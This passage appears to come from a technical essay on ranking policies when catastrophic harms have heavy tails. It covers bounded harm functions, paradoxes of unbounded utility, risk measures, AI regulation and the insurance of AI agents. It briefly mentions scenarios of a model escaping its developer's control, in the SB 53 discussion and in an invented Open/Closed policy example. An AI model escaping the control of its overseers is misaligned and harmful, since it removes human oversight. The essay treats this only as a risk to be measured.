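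When two policies have the same index a, at or below 1, their ranking depends next on the weight of the tail. If catastrophe has probability p and a minimum toll of m, the tail is p · (m/x)^a, so its weight is p · m^a. Halving the probability of catastrophe reduces this weight as much as halving every death toll if the index is 1, or cutting every toll to a quarter if it is 0.5. Guaranteed costs and ordinary accidents affect the ranking only if both the index and the weight are equal.

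### Any cut in the probability is worth any finite cost

Delay beats the baseline at a cost of 2,000 lives, and would still beat it at a cost of 2 million. With a cap of H deaths, reducing the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point prevents an expected number of deaths equal to

0.01 · (9,000 + 10,000 · ln(H/10,000))

This grows without limit as H rises, so it eventually exceeds any fixed cost. With a smaller reduction, this would still happen, but at a higher H.

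Wilkinson reaches the same conclusion about the long-run future. If the skewed version of the settlement model is right and the future is more likely to be good than bad, then any increase in the probability of survival outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson notes that the theories of Easwaran and Meacham also imply this, and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory does. The gain from a higher chance of survival resembles a St Petersburg game, which a risk-neutral theory must rank above every finite amount.

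For pure harm, one can show this without relying on any particular theory. Imagine a third policy, identical to the baseline except that one percentage point of its 10% risk of catastrophe has a cap of 10 trillion deaths. The capped policy is better than the baseline by stochastic dominance. Delay is better than the capped policy, because the two share the remaining 9% risk and differ otherwise by a finite amount, which favours Delay by about 160 expected deaths. So Delay is better than the baseline. If Delay cost more, we could raise the cap and repeat the argument. To reject the conclusion, one has to reject stochastic dominance, the use of expected values for finite differences, or the transitivity of "better than", which allows us to chain the two comparisons together. (Someone could also give up unbounded harm or risk neutrality.)

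The conclusion sounds more extreme than the numbers behind it. The table shows how many certain deaths a one-point cut in the probability of catastrophe would be worth under different caps:

| Cap on deaths | Tail index 1 | Tail index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1,400 | 179,000 |
| 100 trillion | 2,400 | 20 million |
| 10^58 | 12,500 | 2 × 10^29 |
| None | infinite | infinite |

With an index of 1, the cut in risk would not justify the certain loss of 13,000 lives, even if the cap on deaths were 10^58. With an index of 0.5, it would justify losing ten times as many lives with a cap of only 8 billion. The rule that any cut is worth any finite loss treats these cases alike, so it doesn't help a policymaker decide how large a loss to accept.

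Wilkinson is also cautious about applying the result. The correct model of the future might have a defined expectation, or it might be one under which even invariant value theory can't rank our options. In either case, it would not follow that small changes in probability have infinite value.

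## Should the measure of harm be bounded?

A planner could avoid infinite expected harm by giving extra harm less and less weight as the total grows, so that the combined weight never exceeds some maximum. Such a bound on the harm function g is a judgement about how much very large harms should influence decisions, whereas a physical limit on harm would be a fact about the world that evidence could count for or against. Someone might think that at most 10^58 lives are at stake and count every one in full, or think that the number has no limit but that, past some point, further deaths should hardly affect a decision.

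A simple bounded harm function is

g(x) = x / (1 + x/B)

where x is the number of deaths and B is the maximum weight. If B is 8 billion, a thousand deaths count as almost exactly 1,000, 8 billion deaths count as 4 billion, and no disaster counts as more than 8 billion. More deaths are always worse, and expected harm is finite under every probability distribution. (Weitzman's consumption floor is also a bound on the weight of harm, while Jones's utility function with η above 1 puts one on benefits.)

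### A disaster that is worse than itself

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano showed that unbounded preferences conflict with very weak principles of rational choice. The argument doesn't assume that people maximise expected utility, or even that they have a utility function. Stated for harms, it makes three assumptions:

- Antisymmetry: if one prospect is worse than another, the other is not also worse than it.
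- Unboundedness: there is an endless list of disasters, each more than twice as bad as the last, so that a 50% chance of the next one is worse than the certainty of the current one.
- Dominance: if we replace every gamble in a mixture with a better one and keep the probabilities the same, the mixture gets better. This applies even to a mixture of infinitely many gambles.

In a series of disasters that kill 1, 3, 9, 27 people and so on, a 50% chance of each disaster after the first is worse than the certainty of the one before it. For example, a 50% chance of 3 deaths is worse than one certain death. A gamble over these disasters could kill nobody with probability 1/2, one person with probability 1/4, 3 people with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on.

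We can describe the same game in two stages. With probability 1/2 we face an even chance of 0 or 1 death, with probability 1/4 an even chance of 0 or 3, with probability 1/8 an even chance of 0 or 9, and so on. Each outcome has the same overall probability as before. We then replace each even chance with a better, certain outcome. We replace "0 or 1" with 0 deaths, "0 or 3" with 1 death, "0 or 9" with 3 deaths, and so on. By dominance, the new game is better than the old one. But the new game results in 0 deaths with probability 1/2, 1 death with probability 1/4, 3 deaths with probability 1/8, and so on, so it is the old game. The game is therefore worse than itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

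The ranking methods that allow unbounded value do so by rejecting dominance for some infinite mixtures. Christiano's second result makes this rejection harder to accept when both benefits and harms are unbounded, because it assumes only a weaker kind of dominance, under which a mixture of gambles is worse than a fixed outcome if every gamble in it is worse, and better if every gamble in it is better.

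Suppose a game's net harm is 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the outcomes from the start, the first pair gives a 2/3 chance of 1 and a 1/3 chance of −3, which averages −1/3. Every later pair is also beneficial on average, so the game is better than nothing happening. If we instead leave the first outcome by itself and pair the rest, the first pair gives a 2/3 chance of −3 and a 1/3 chance of 9, which averages 1. Every part of the game is then harmful on average, so the same game is worse than nothing happening.

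Gambles whose harms and benefits cancel exactly also cause trouble. If the net harms are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, each consecutive pair adds zero to the expected harm, so the gamble seems as good as nothing happening. But if we set aside the first outcome and pair the rest, it seems as bad as a 50% chance of one death.

These results are the strongest argument for a bound, because they assume only modest principles. But all three need a single gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes, and someone could accept dominance only for finite mixtures.

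### Good bets that add up to a sure loss

The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that unbounded utility exposes people to a certain loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a version with dollars, which also works with lives. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and a planner may take any of the following bets:

| Bet | Lives lost | Lives saved | Expected lives saved |
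|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if it never lands tails | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 9 if on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 2 | 21 if on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if on toss 3 | 45 if on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

The list continues forever, and every bet saves lives on average. But a planner who takes all of them is certain to lose one life. For example, if tails first comes up on toss 2, bet 2 saves 9 people and bet 3 kills 10. A planner who stops after a finite number of bets still saves lives on average. As that number grows, the average approaches 2 lives, but the probability of losing a life approaches 1. *Trust in Bayes* points out that the argument only requires utility to grow without limit, not to be proportional to lives.

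In a passage quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, McGee grants that nobody can place infinitely many bets but thinks it would be surprising if rationality depended on this limit.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that a set of infinitely many choices can be bad even if each choice is good, and that this can happen with bounded utility. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may keep whatever she takes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whichever other pieces she takes, one more makes her better off, yet taking them all is a disaster. Eve's utility can be bounded, since there is only one apple. Arntzenius and colleagues also split McGee's bets among infinitely many people, each risking $1 to win more than $2. Every bet is then good even for someone with bounded utility, but the group still loses a dollar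 for certain. This reply seems right, so McGee's bets are weak evidence for a bound.

Another case in the same paper is harder to dismiss because it involves only two decisions. It concerns lottery tickets, but we can restate it with two policies, A and B, whose death tolls always differ by a factor of two. For n = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

Pr(A kills 2ⁿ and B kills 2ⁿ⁺¹) = (1/8) · (3/4)ⁿ

and the same holds with A and B exchanged. The two policies therefore have the same distribution, with an infinite mean. Suppose an analyst finds out that A would kill 4 people. B would then kill 8 with probability 3/7 or 2 with probability 4/7, which averages about 4.6, so the analyst recommends A. The analyst would recommend A whatever its toll turned out to be. By the same reasoning, an analyst who investigated B instead would always recommend B. This can't happen if g is bounded, because the two policies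 then have the same finite expected harm, and neither can be better on average for every possible finding.

### What Savage's axioms imply

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a set of axioms from which one can derive a person's probabilities and utilities. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) reports that Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that these axioms also imply bounded utility.

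The St Petersburg disaster shows how unbounded harm conflicts with Savage's axioms. If harm is unbounded, this disaster is worse than any fixed number of deaths. A second version kills 3 people instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads, and is otherwise the same. One of Savage's axioms implies that a prospect is at least as bad as another if it is at least as bad as each of the other's possible outcomes. The original is worse than every possible outcome of the second version, so it must be at least as bad as the second version. But another axiom implies that the second version is strictly worse, because it does more harm if the first toss lands heads and the same harm otherwise.

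Wakker attributes the bound on utility in Savage's theory to the requirement that people be able to rank every possible act, including acts with infinite expected utility. Wakker relaxes only that requirement and shows that the rest of the theory then holds with unbounded utility. So Savage's result supports a bound only if a rational person must be able to rank every act, an assumption Wakker considers the most questionable in decision theory.

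### Giving every computable hypothesis some probability

The mathematician Peter de Blanc found a similar problem for an idealised reasoner that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer could calculate, as theoretical models of AI such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI do. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc proved that if such a reasoner has a computable utility function, its expected utilities converge if and only if that function is bounded.

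The proof depends on how fast the largest outputs of computer programs grow. With all programs listed in order, M(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before stopping. M grows too fast for any computable function f to stay above it. For any such f, one can write a program that finds its own position p in the list, calculates f(p) and outputs a larger number, so M(p) is larger than f(p).

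Each program corresponds to a hypothesis on which an untested action does at least as much harm as the number the program outputs. The reasoner gives the nth hypothesis at least some computable probability, such as a fixed multiple of 1/2ⁿ. Because M grows faster than the reciprocal of this probability, infinitely many hypotheses have a probability times harm of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge. Informally, a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe may be about a thousand times less likely, but the harm it describes can be far more than a thousand times greater.

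More data does not help, because any finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many of these hypotheses. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved that, for utilities that depend on what the reasoner perceives, expected utility is undefined under every policy if utility is unbounded in both directions. If only harm is unbounded, expected harm is infinite under every policy.

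De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion, including a smaller set of hypotheses and a utility function that no computer could calculate, but considers a bounded utility function the simplest. A human analyst with a short list of models already uses a smaller set of hypotheses. The theorem is more worrying for someone who wants to design an AI that considers every possibility and maximises an unbounded utility function.

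A bound can also help in models with weaker assumptions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) studies programs that design their successors. Their expected utility converges when their fitness does, provided that the average utility of programs at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness. Without such conditions, even a small chance of one catastrophic program could drive expected utility to minus infinity.

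### Restricting the gambles instead

An unbounded harm function causes trouble only when the probabilities make expected harm infinite or undefined, so one can keep the function and restrict the gambles. Wakker's condition admits a gamble only if cutting off its outcomes at a sufficiently extreme point changes its value by an arbitrarily small amount. Normal distributions meet this condition, as do power laws with an index above 1 when harm is linear. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes revised axioms with a similar effect. They give the St Petersburg game a secondary status and exclude the version whose payoffs alternate in sign.

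This restriction is mathematically consistent. If two gambles have finite expected harm, so does any mixture of them, and so does either of them after we learn something that had a positive probability. The standard axioms of expected utility need only finite mixtures.

But an infinite mixture can break the restriction. Suppose an analyst is sure that losses follow a power law with an index a between 1 and 2, and considers every value in that range equally likely. Linear harm has a finite mean of a/(a − 1) for each index, but the average of these means is infinite. If the range starts at 1.01 instead of 1, the average is 5.7, and if it starts at 1.0001, the average is 10.2. To get a finite average, the analyst would need a reason to exclude indices very close to 1.

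One could also build the restriction into the probabilities by dividing the probability of each hypothesis by one plus the expected harm it predicts and then rescaling. That makes total expected harm finite as long as each hypothesis predicts a finite amount. But it means believing a disaster is unlikely because it would be bad, which is a kind of wishful thinking.

Restricting the gambles is a good answer to the claim that unbounded harm is incoherent. But it does not help a planner whose evidence supports a distribution that the restriction excludes, such as the one in Wilkinson's settlement model, because the theory doesn't rank that planner's options.

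### Ignoring vast harms or obeying tiny probabilities

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory of risky choice is reckless, timid or non-transitive, and that all three features are unattractive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormously better. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B, and B above C, without ranking A above C.

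The same problem arises for harm. Suppose a disaster is certain to kill a million people. A disaster ten times as large with 99.9% of the probability seems worse, and one ten times larger again with 99.9% of that probability seems worse still. After 50,000 steps, the disaster would kill 10^50,006 people but would have a probability of only about 1 in 5 × 10^21. If every step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, we should sacrifice a million people to remove that tiny risk. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) calls this kind of view fanaticism.

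The economist Robert Aumann saw such conclusions as a reason for bounding utility. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his argument: without a bound, for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be good enough to justify risking a long and happy life. Arntzenius and colleagues, by contrast, find a similar preference perfectly coherent. They imagine a man who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of extra years of life, however small, if there were enough of those years. Only an unbounded utility function can represent his preferences.

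A planner with a bounded harm function avoids recklessness but has to reject one of the steps. With the function above and B at 8 billion, this happens once the death toll passes about 7.2 trillion. Above that toll, the planner would accept a disaster ten times larger in exchange for cutting its probability from 10% to 9.99%.

A physical limit on harm also weakens the argument. If at most 10^58 lives are at stake, the chain ends after 52 steps, when the probability is still about 95%. But a planner who counts every life in full would still sacrifice almost 100 million people to remove a 1 in 10^50 chance of losing all those lives.

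*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) draws a different lesson from Beckstead and Thomas: we can stop using formal decision theory when the values are huge. This is reasonable for most people, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction would need a replacement.

### Other costs of a bound

A bound on total harm can also lead a planner to prefer policies that are worse for everyone. Suppose one policy carries a 10% risk that all 8 billion people die, and another is certain to kill 720 million people chosen at random. Everyone has a 10% chance of dying under the first policy and a 9% chance under the second. If B is 8 billion, the expected weighted harm is 0.1 × 4 billion = 400 million under the first and about 661 million under the second, so the planner chooses the first. A bounded function that rises steeply at first could avoid this particular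 result, but every bounded function has to flatten eventually.

If g applies to the total harm in the universe, the weight of a new disaster also depends on unrelated disasters. If 8 trillion people had already died on distant planets, another million deaths on Earth would count for about a millionth as much as they otherwise would. Russell discusses Beckstead and Thomas's argument for fanaticism, which is based on this kind of "strange dependence on space and time".

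Bounding harm but not benefits would be worse still. *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection* (2025) finds that expected utility stays sensitive to large losses only if their disutility eventually outweighs the utility of equally large gains. If B is 8 billion and every life saved counts in full, a planner would accept a 99% chance of killing a trillion people for a 1% chance of saving a trillion, because the expected gain would be 10 billion lives and the expected loss would count as about 7.9 billion.

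### Bending the scale without a bound

Wilkinson considers a middle way that gives extreme outcomes less weight without setting a maximum. The planner maximises expected utility, using a utility function that flattens out for very good and very bad futures but never becomes completely flat. Such a function can give a finite expected utility to options whose expected value is undefined.

By the power-law test, harm that counts as x^q has a finite expectation only if q is smaller than the tail index a. Wilkinson's Aquila game has an index of 1/2, so taking the square root of the value is not quite enough. For a power law with that index, starting at 1, the results are:

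| Exponent, q | Expected weighted harm | Share from tolls above 8 billion | How much worse a toll 1,000 times larger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.01% | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.3% | 5.6 times |
| 0.4 | 5 | 10% | 16 times |
| 0.49 | 50 | 80% | 30 times |
| 0.5 | infinite | not defined | 32 times |

An exponent just below the limit gives a finite answer that still depends mostly on the far tail. To make the answer robust, the planner needs an exponent of about 0.25, which means treating the death of 8 billion people as less than six times as bad as the death of 8 million. People who worry about catastrophes usually want to give large disasters extra weight, but this function gives them less weight per death.

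The logarithm gives a finite expected harm for every power law, since the mean of ln X is 1/a, which is 2 when a is 0.5. But the expectation is infinite for some heavier tails, such as one in which the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/ln x. Menger showed that no unbounded function gives a finite expectation for every distribution. Using the logarithm therefore still requires a limit on how heavy the tail could be, though a weaker one than linear harm requires.

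Wilkinson does not endorse this approach. Anyone who uses it chooses an attitude to risk to make the calculation work, instead of deriving that attitude from people's own attitudes or from simple cases where our intuitions are clear. There are also strong independent arguments for risk neutrality in ethics, such as John Harsanyi's theorem on adding up individual welfare. These objections apply to a hard bound as well, if its only justification is that it makes the expectation finite.

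### Two bounds that reverse a choice about AI

This example compares two invented policies for advanced AI. Under Open, developers release powerful models widely, and there is a 10% chance that someone uses one to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people. Under Closed, a single laboratory controls the models and prevents such misuse, but there is a 0.1% chance that it loses control of them and humanity dies out. Extinction would mean the loss of 100 trillion lives, based on Greaves and colleagues' cautious estimate of the number of future people.

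Two planners agree on all these figures and use the same formula, g(x) = x/(1 + x/B). One sets B at 8 billion, so no disaster can count for more than the number of people now alive. The other thinks future generations deserve more weight and sets B at 80 billion.

| Maximum weight, B | Expected weighted harm, Open | Expected weighted harm, Closed | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.1 × 98.8 million = 9.9 million | 0.001 × 8.0 billion = 8.0 million | Closed |
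| 80 billion | 0.1 × 99.9 million = 10.0 million | 0.001 × 79.9 billion = 79.9 million | Open |
| No bound | 0.1 × 100 million = 10 million | 0.001 × 100 trillion = 100 billion | Open |

The ranking changes when B is about 9.9 billion. The bound hardly affects Open, because 100 million deaths is far below either maximum, but it almost completely determines the result for Closed.

The planners could try to choose B by asking how many certain deaths would be as bad as a 50% chance of an arbitrarily large disaster. With this function, the answer is B. But few people have firm intuitions about whether that number is 8 billion or 80 billion.

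Averaging the two functions favors the one with the higher bound. If each gets half the weight, Closed scores 44 million and Open 9.9 million, so the higher bound determines the ranking. If the planner considers ever higher bounds and the average value of B is infinite, the averaged function is unbounded.

In this example, raising B tenfold has almost the same effect on Closed as raising the probability of extinction tenfold. Evidence about AI could help the planners estimate that probability, but it could not determine what B should be.

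## What can a risk analyst report instead of expected harm?

A bounded harm function gives a finite average, but choosing one requires a value judgement that readers may not share. An analyst can leave that judgement to readers by describing the distribution of harm directly. Banks and insurers have standard measures for this, and several are well defined even when the mean is infinite.

### Four measures on one example

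Suppose a company sells AI agents that act on its customers' computer systems, and must choose between two designs. With the Standard design, losses are at least $1 million every year and follow a power law with tail index 0.8. With the Guarded design, an extra safeguard prevents all losses in 90% of years. But staff come to rely on it, so any failure that gets past it spreads further before someone notices, and the tail index is 0.5. For a loss of x million dollars, with x at least 1:

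Standard: Pr(loss > x) = x^(−0.8)

Guarded: Pr(loss > x) = 0.1 · x^(−0.5)

Both designs have an infinite expected loss. Other measures give the following results:

| Measure of yearly loss | Standard | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding $1 billion | 0.40% | 0.32% |
| Chance of exceeding $1 trillion | 0.0016% | 0.010% |
| 99% quantile | $316 million | $100 million |
| 99.9% quantile | $5.6 billion | $10 billion |
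| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | infinite | infinite |
| Mean, losses capped at $1 billion | $15.9 million | $6.2 million |
| Mean, losses capped at $50 billion | $39.5 million | $44.6 million |
| Mean, losses capped at $100 trillion | $195 million | $2.0 billion |

Exceedance probabilities and quantiles exist for every distribution. An exceedance probability is the chance that harm is greater than a stated level. A quantile is the level that harm exceeds with a stated probability. For example, the 99% quantile is the loss that the company exceeds in one year out of a hundred. In finance, a quantile of loss is called value at risk.

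Their weakness is that they don't measure how large losses are beyond the chosen point. If every loss above $1 billion became a hundred times larger, neither the chance of exceeding $1 billion nor the 99% quantile would change. Guarded looks better on both, although it is six times as likely to lose more than $1 trillion. A regulator who relied on either figure would reward the company for making rare disasters worse.

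Real AI incidents may show a similar pattern. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, incidents fell by about 80% relative to usage between 2023 and 2025, while the worst incidents became more severe. The data are noisy, but an analyst who tracked only the incident rate would report a large improvement.

Reporting exceedance probabilities at several levels helps. Here they show that Guarded is safer up to about $2.2 billion and more dangerous above that. (If one design were safer at every level, it would stochastically dominate the other, and the analyst would need no further measure.)

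A quantile always exists, but its value can still be uncertain. Standard's 99.9% quantile is $5.6 billion with a tail index of 0.8, but $19 billion with an index of 0.7 and $2.2 billion with 0.9. Quantiles further out depend more on the assumed tail.

### Expected shortfall and capped means

Expected shortfall is meant to fix the blind spot of value at risk by averaging all the cases beyond the quantile:

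ES(p) = (1/(1 − p)) · ∫ Q(u) du, from p to 1

where Q(u) is the quantile at probability u. With p = 0.99, this is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. When losses can't be negative, expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean is, because the outcomes below the quantile contribute only a finite amount to the mean. The measure that takes the worst cases most seriously is therefore unavailable when they matter most.

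Like the mean, the average of the worst 1% of losses is finite but unstable when the tail index is just above 1. If losses start at $1 million, this average is about $720 million for an index of 1.1 and nearly $10 billion for an index of 1.01.

The problem is hard to see in simulations, as it is for the mean. In 10,000 simulated years of Standard, the worst 1% is 100 years. The largest loss is typically about $158 billion, which alone adds $1.6 billion to the estimated shortfall. With a million simulated years, the largest loss typically adds $5 billion.

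Chen and Wang mention a compromise called range value at risk, which averages the quantiles between two levels. Between the 99% and 99.9% quantiles, the average is $1.09 billion for Standard and $1.00 billion for Guarded. This average is finite because it leaves out the worst 0.1% of years, when Guarded does most of its damage.

A capped mean does count those years, but only up to the cap. Guarded has the lower capped mean if the cap is below about $32 billion and the higher one if the cap is above that. An analyst who reports only one capped mean therefore determines the ranking by choosing the cap. Reporting results for several caps lets readers see where the ranking changes.

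### What AI rules and frameworks use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses a threshold to define catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill defines it as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law covers particular scenarios, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. The law excludes harm from publicly accessible information and from lawful federal activity.

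This definition doesn't use an average, so it works whether or not mean harm is finite. It also doesn't require anyone to put a dollar value on a death. But it puts an incident that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills 8 billion, and it doesn't count a thousand incidents that each kill 20 people at all. It also doesn't give a number for how probable a risk must be to count as "material". If each loss in the example were property damage from a single incident, Guarded would be slightly less likely than Standard to cross the legal threshold.

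The law requires more than a yes-or-no answer. According to CalMatters, large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. These summaries could include exceedance probabilities at several levels of harm.

The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 also used thresholds, though mainly for what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model that reached a threshold needed stronger safeguards. The frameworks did not require the companies to calculate expected harm.

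In R-BED, Srivastava's method for authorising AI systems, expected loss is only one of several things to report. Srivastava allows value at risk and expected shortfall only if there is a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise the analyst describes severe but plausible events, called stress scenarios, and lists their assumptions without assigning a probability. For the company in the example, one scenario might be a faulty model update that damages every customer's data on the same day. The analyst would assess whether the company and its customers could withstand it.

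Every severe or irreversible consequence needs at least one stress scenario. Without one, the claim that the system can withstand stress counts as unresolved, and the rules forbid full deployment while any claim tied to such a consequence is unresolved, even if the expected loss is low.

R-BED also gives bounds for cases where evidence is thin. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, the chance of both failing is 2% if the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and Srivastava recommends using the whole range. An exceedance probability that assumes several safeguards fail independently could therefore be five times too low.

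This approach seems right for AI catastrophes, for which nobody has a defensible loss distribution. But a company can't work out how much to spend on preventing a scenario without knowing its probability, and it can pass by choosing a mild one. Srivastava also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

### What an insurance limit leaves out

An insurance policy turns an unbounded loss into a bounded one for the insurer. If L is the loss, D the deductible and C the policy limit, the insurer pays

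min(max(L − D, 0), C)

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to price insurance for AI agents. The premium is the expected payment plus a margin, plus a charge proportional to the expected shortfall in the worst 5% of cases. The expected payment and the expected shortfall are both finite because the payment has a limit. In the paper's test on 1,000 records of real coding agents at work, stepping in whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of review cut that shortfall by 72%. But the worst 5% is only 50 records, so the result is little evidence about rarer failures.

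Suppose an insurer covers the Standard design with a limit of $1 billion and no deductible. The expected payment is $15.9 million a year, which is the capped mean in the table. The loss exceeds the limit in 0.4% of years. Half of those losses are above $2.4 billion, and one in ten is above $17.8 billion. The company pays the excess until it goes bankrupt, and the victims or the state bear the rest. If total losses can't exceed $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the uninsured part averages $179 million a year. The premium would therefore reflect about 8% of the expected harm.

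*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that the private market as a whole will offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and virtually none for larger ones. For comparison, it puts US losses at about $150 billion for the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion for Covid-19. With total losses capped at $100 trillion, the part below $50 billion makes up 20% of Standard's expected loss and 2% of Guarded's.

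For larger losses, the plan relies mostly on governments, which industry mutuals and catastrophe bonds (which pay out from investors' money after a disaster) could supplement. No institution can insure against human extinction, but according to the plan, insuring smaller, related risks might help to control the risk of extinction.

### When sharing risks makes them worse

Insurance normally works because an insurer with many independent clients can predict its average loss. With infinite-mean losses, sharing can have the opposite effect.

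Take two companies whose independent losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with index 1. Alone, each has a probability of 1/x of losing more than x million dollars. If they agree to split all losses equally, the probability that each one's share exceeds x is

1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²)

The extra term is positive for every x above 1, so each company is now more likely to lose more than any given amount above $1 million. The chance of losing more than $2 million rises from 50% to 64%, and the chance of losing more than $10 million rises from 10% to 11.5%.

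Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that this happens for any number of independent Pareto losses with the same index of 1 or less, however the members divide them. Sharing reduces what each company pays for its own losses, but it must also pay part of everyone else's. When the mean is infinite, the greater frequency of payments outweighs their smaller size. The result also holds if losses occur only after rare triggering events, which is closer to how catastrophes happen.

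When n companies share their losses equally, an extreme loss of x for each usually means that one company lost about nx before sharing. With tail index a, a loss of nx is n^a times less likely than a loss of x, but any of the n companies could suffer it. Sharing therefore multiplies each company's chance of an extreme loss by roughly n^(1−a). For 100 companies, this factor is about 2.5 if a is 0.8 and 0.1 if a is 1.5.

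If 100 companies with the Standard design shared their losses, each one's chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year would rise from 0.4% to about 1%. Regulators who add up the companies' values at risk would underestimate the group's risk. If each company held reserves equal to its own 99% quantile, the group would have $31.6 billion, but the 99% quantile of the group's total loss is about $100 billion.

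*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that every extra member makes an equal-shares pool worse, even if the pool covers only the part of each loss above a fixed amount, as reinsurance often does. With St Petersburg losses, an extra member doesn't always make the pool worse. One company alone has a 25% chance of losing at least 8, while each of three companies that share equally has a 23.8% chance. With two, four or eight companies, sharing never lowers the chance of exceeding any level of loss.

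Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, shows that spreading independent losses always raises the chance that a member's loss will exceed levels near zero, because each member bears some loss more often. This effect sometimes extends to every level when the mean loss is infinite, but it can't when the mean is finite.

Convex risk measures, which include expected shortfall, always favour diversification, but Chen and Wang point out that they are infinite for these losses. An analyst therefore can't avoid the problem by using one. Chen and Wang also describe a market model in which companies with such risks might swap entire risks but would never share them.

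A cap on each company's loss makes the mean finite, so pooling works again if the pool is large enough. The size needed depends on the cap. Suppose we want each member's share to have a standard deviation of no more than a tenth of its mean. Under the Standard design, this takes about 2,500 companies with a cap of $1 billion and about 17 million with a cap of $100 trillion. A contractual limit can therefore make insurance workable even when the cap set by the size of the world economy is too high to do so.

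### Do AI losses behave this way?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that if losses have heavy enough tails, "portfolio diversification breaks down entirely", because a single loss can dwarf the rest of an insurer's business. Its evidence is that the largest AI losses are growing, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025, but that growth doesn't show that the mean loss is infinite.

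The more immediate danger is that losses are correlated. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could harm thousands of insured businesses at once. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no public product that covers such a build-up of losses across many clients. They argue that this risk fails two of the usual tests of insurability, because the losses are correlated and clients would not pay a premium that reflected the largest possible loss.

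Correlation can stop diversification from reducing risk, even when every loss is small and finite. Xu and colleagues give a formula for this effect. Suppose a shared model failure has a 1% chance each year and would cost every client of an insurer $10 million, while an ordinary year costs each client $10,000 on average. The expected loss is about $110,000 per client. The standard deviation of the average loss stays above $990,000 however many clients the insurer has.

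Leung and colleagues overstate the problem for an insurer when they call the maximum loss from such a failure "unbounded in the limit" on the grounds that the number of clients keeps growing. An insurer with 10,000 clients, each with a limit of $50 million, can owe at most $500 billion. That is finite, but it is ten times what *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts private insurers will cover.

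Leung and colleagues expect the first measures to be contractual promises from model providers and the use of several providers, and the last to be a government backstop. Catastrophe bonds would need an agreed trigger, but a measurable event such as an outage may not match clients' losses.

### A checklist for published figures

Suppose the company publishes an expected loss of $39.5 million a year for the Standard design. A reader should ask four questions, which apply equally to an estimate of deaths:

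- What counts as harm? This figure counts only direct losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output. If every dollar of loss above $10 billion counted ten times, the figure would be $147 million.
- How heavy is the tail, and what is the evidence for it? The figure assumes an index of 0.8. An index of 0.9 would give $20.5 million, and 0.7 would give $83 million.
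- Where is the cap, and who chose it? This figure stops at $50 billion. A cap of $1 billion would give $15.9 million, and a cap of $100 trillion would give $195 million.
- How far does the figure move when several assumptions change together? With an index of 0.9 and a cap of $1 billion, it is $11 million. With an index of 0.7 and a cap of $100 trillion, it is $835 million.
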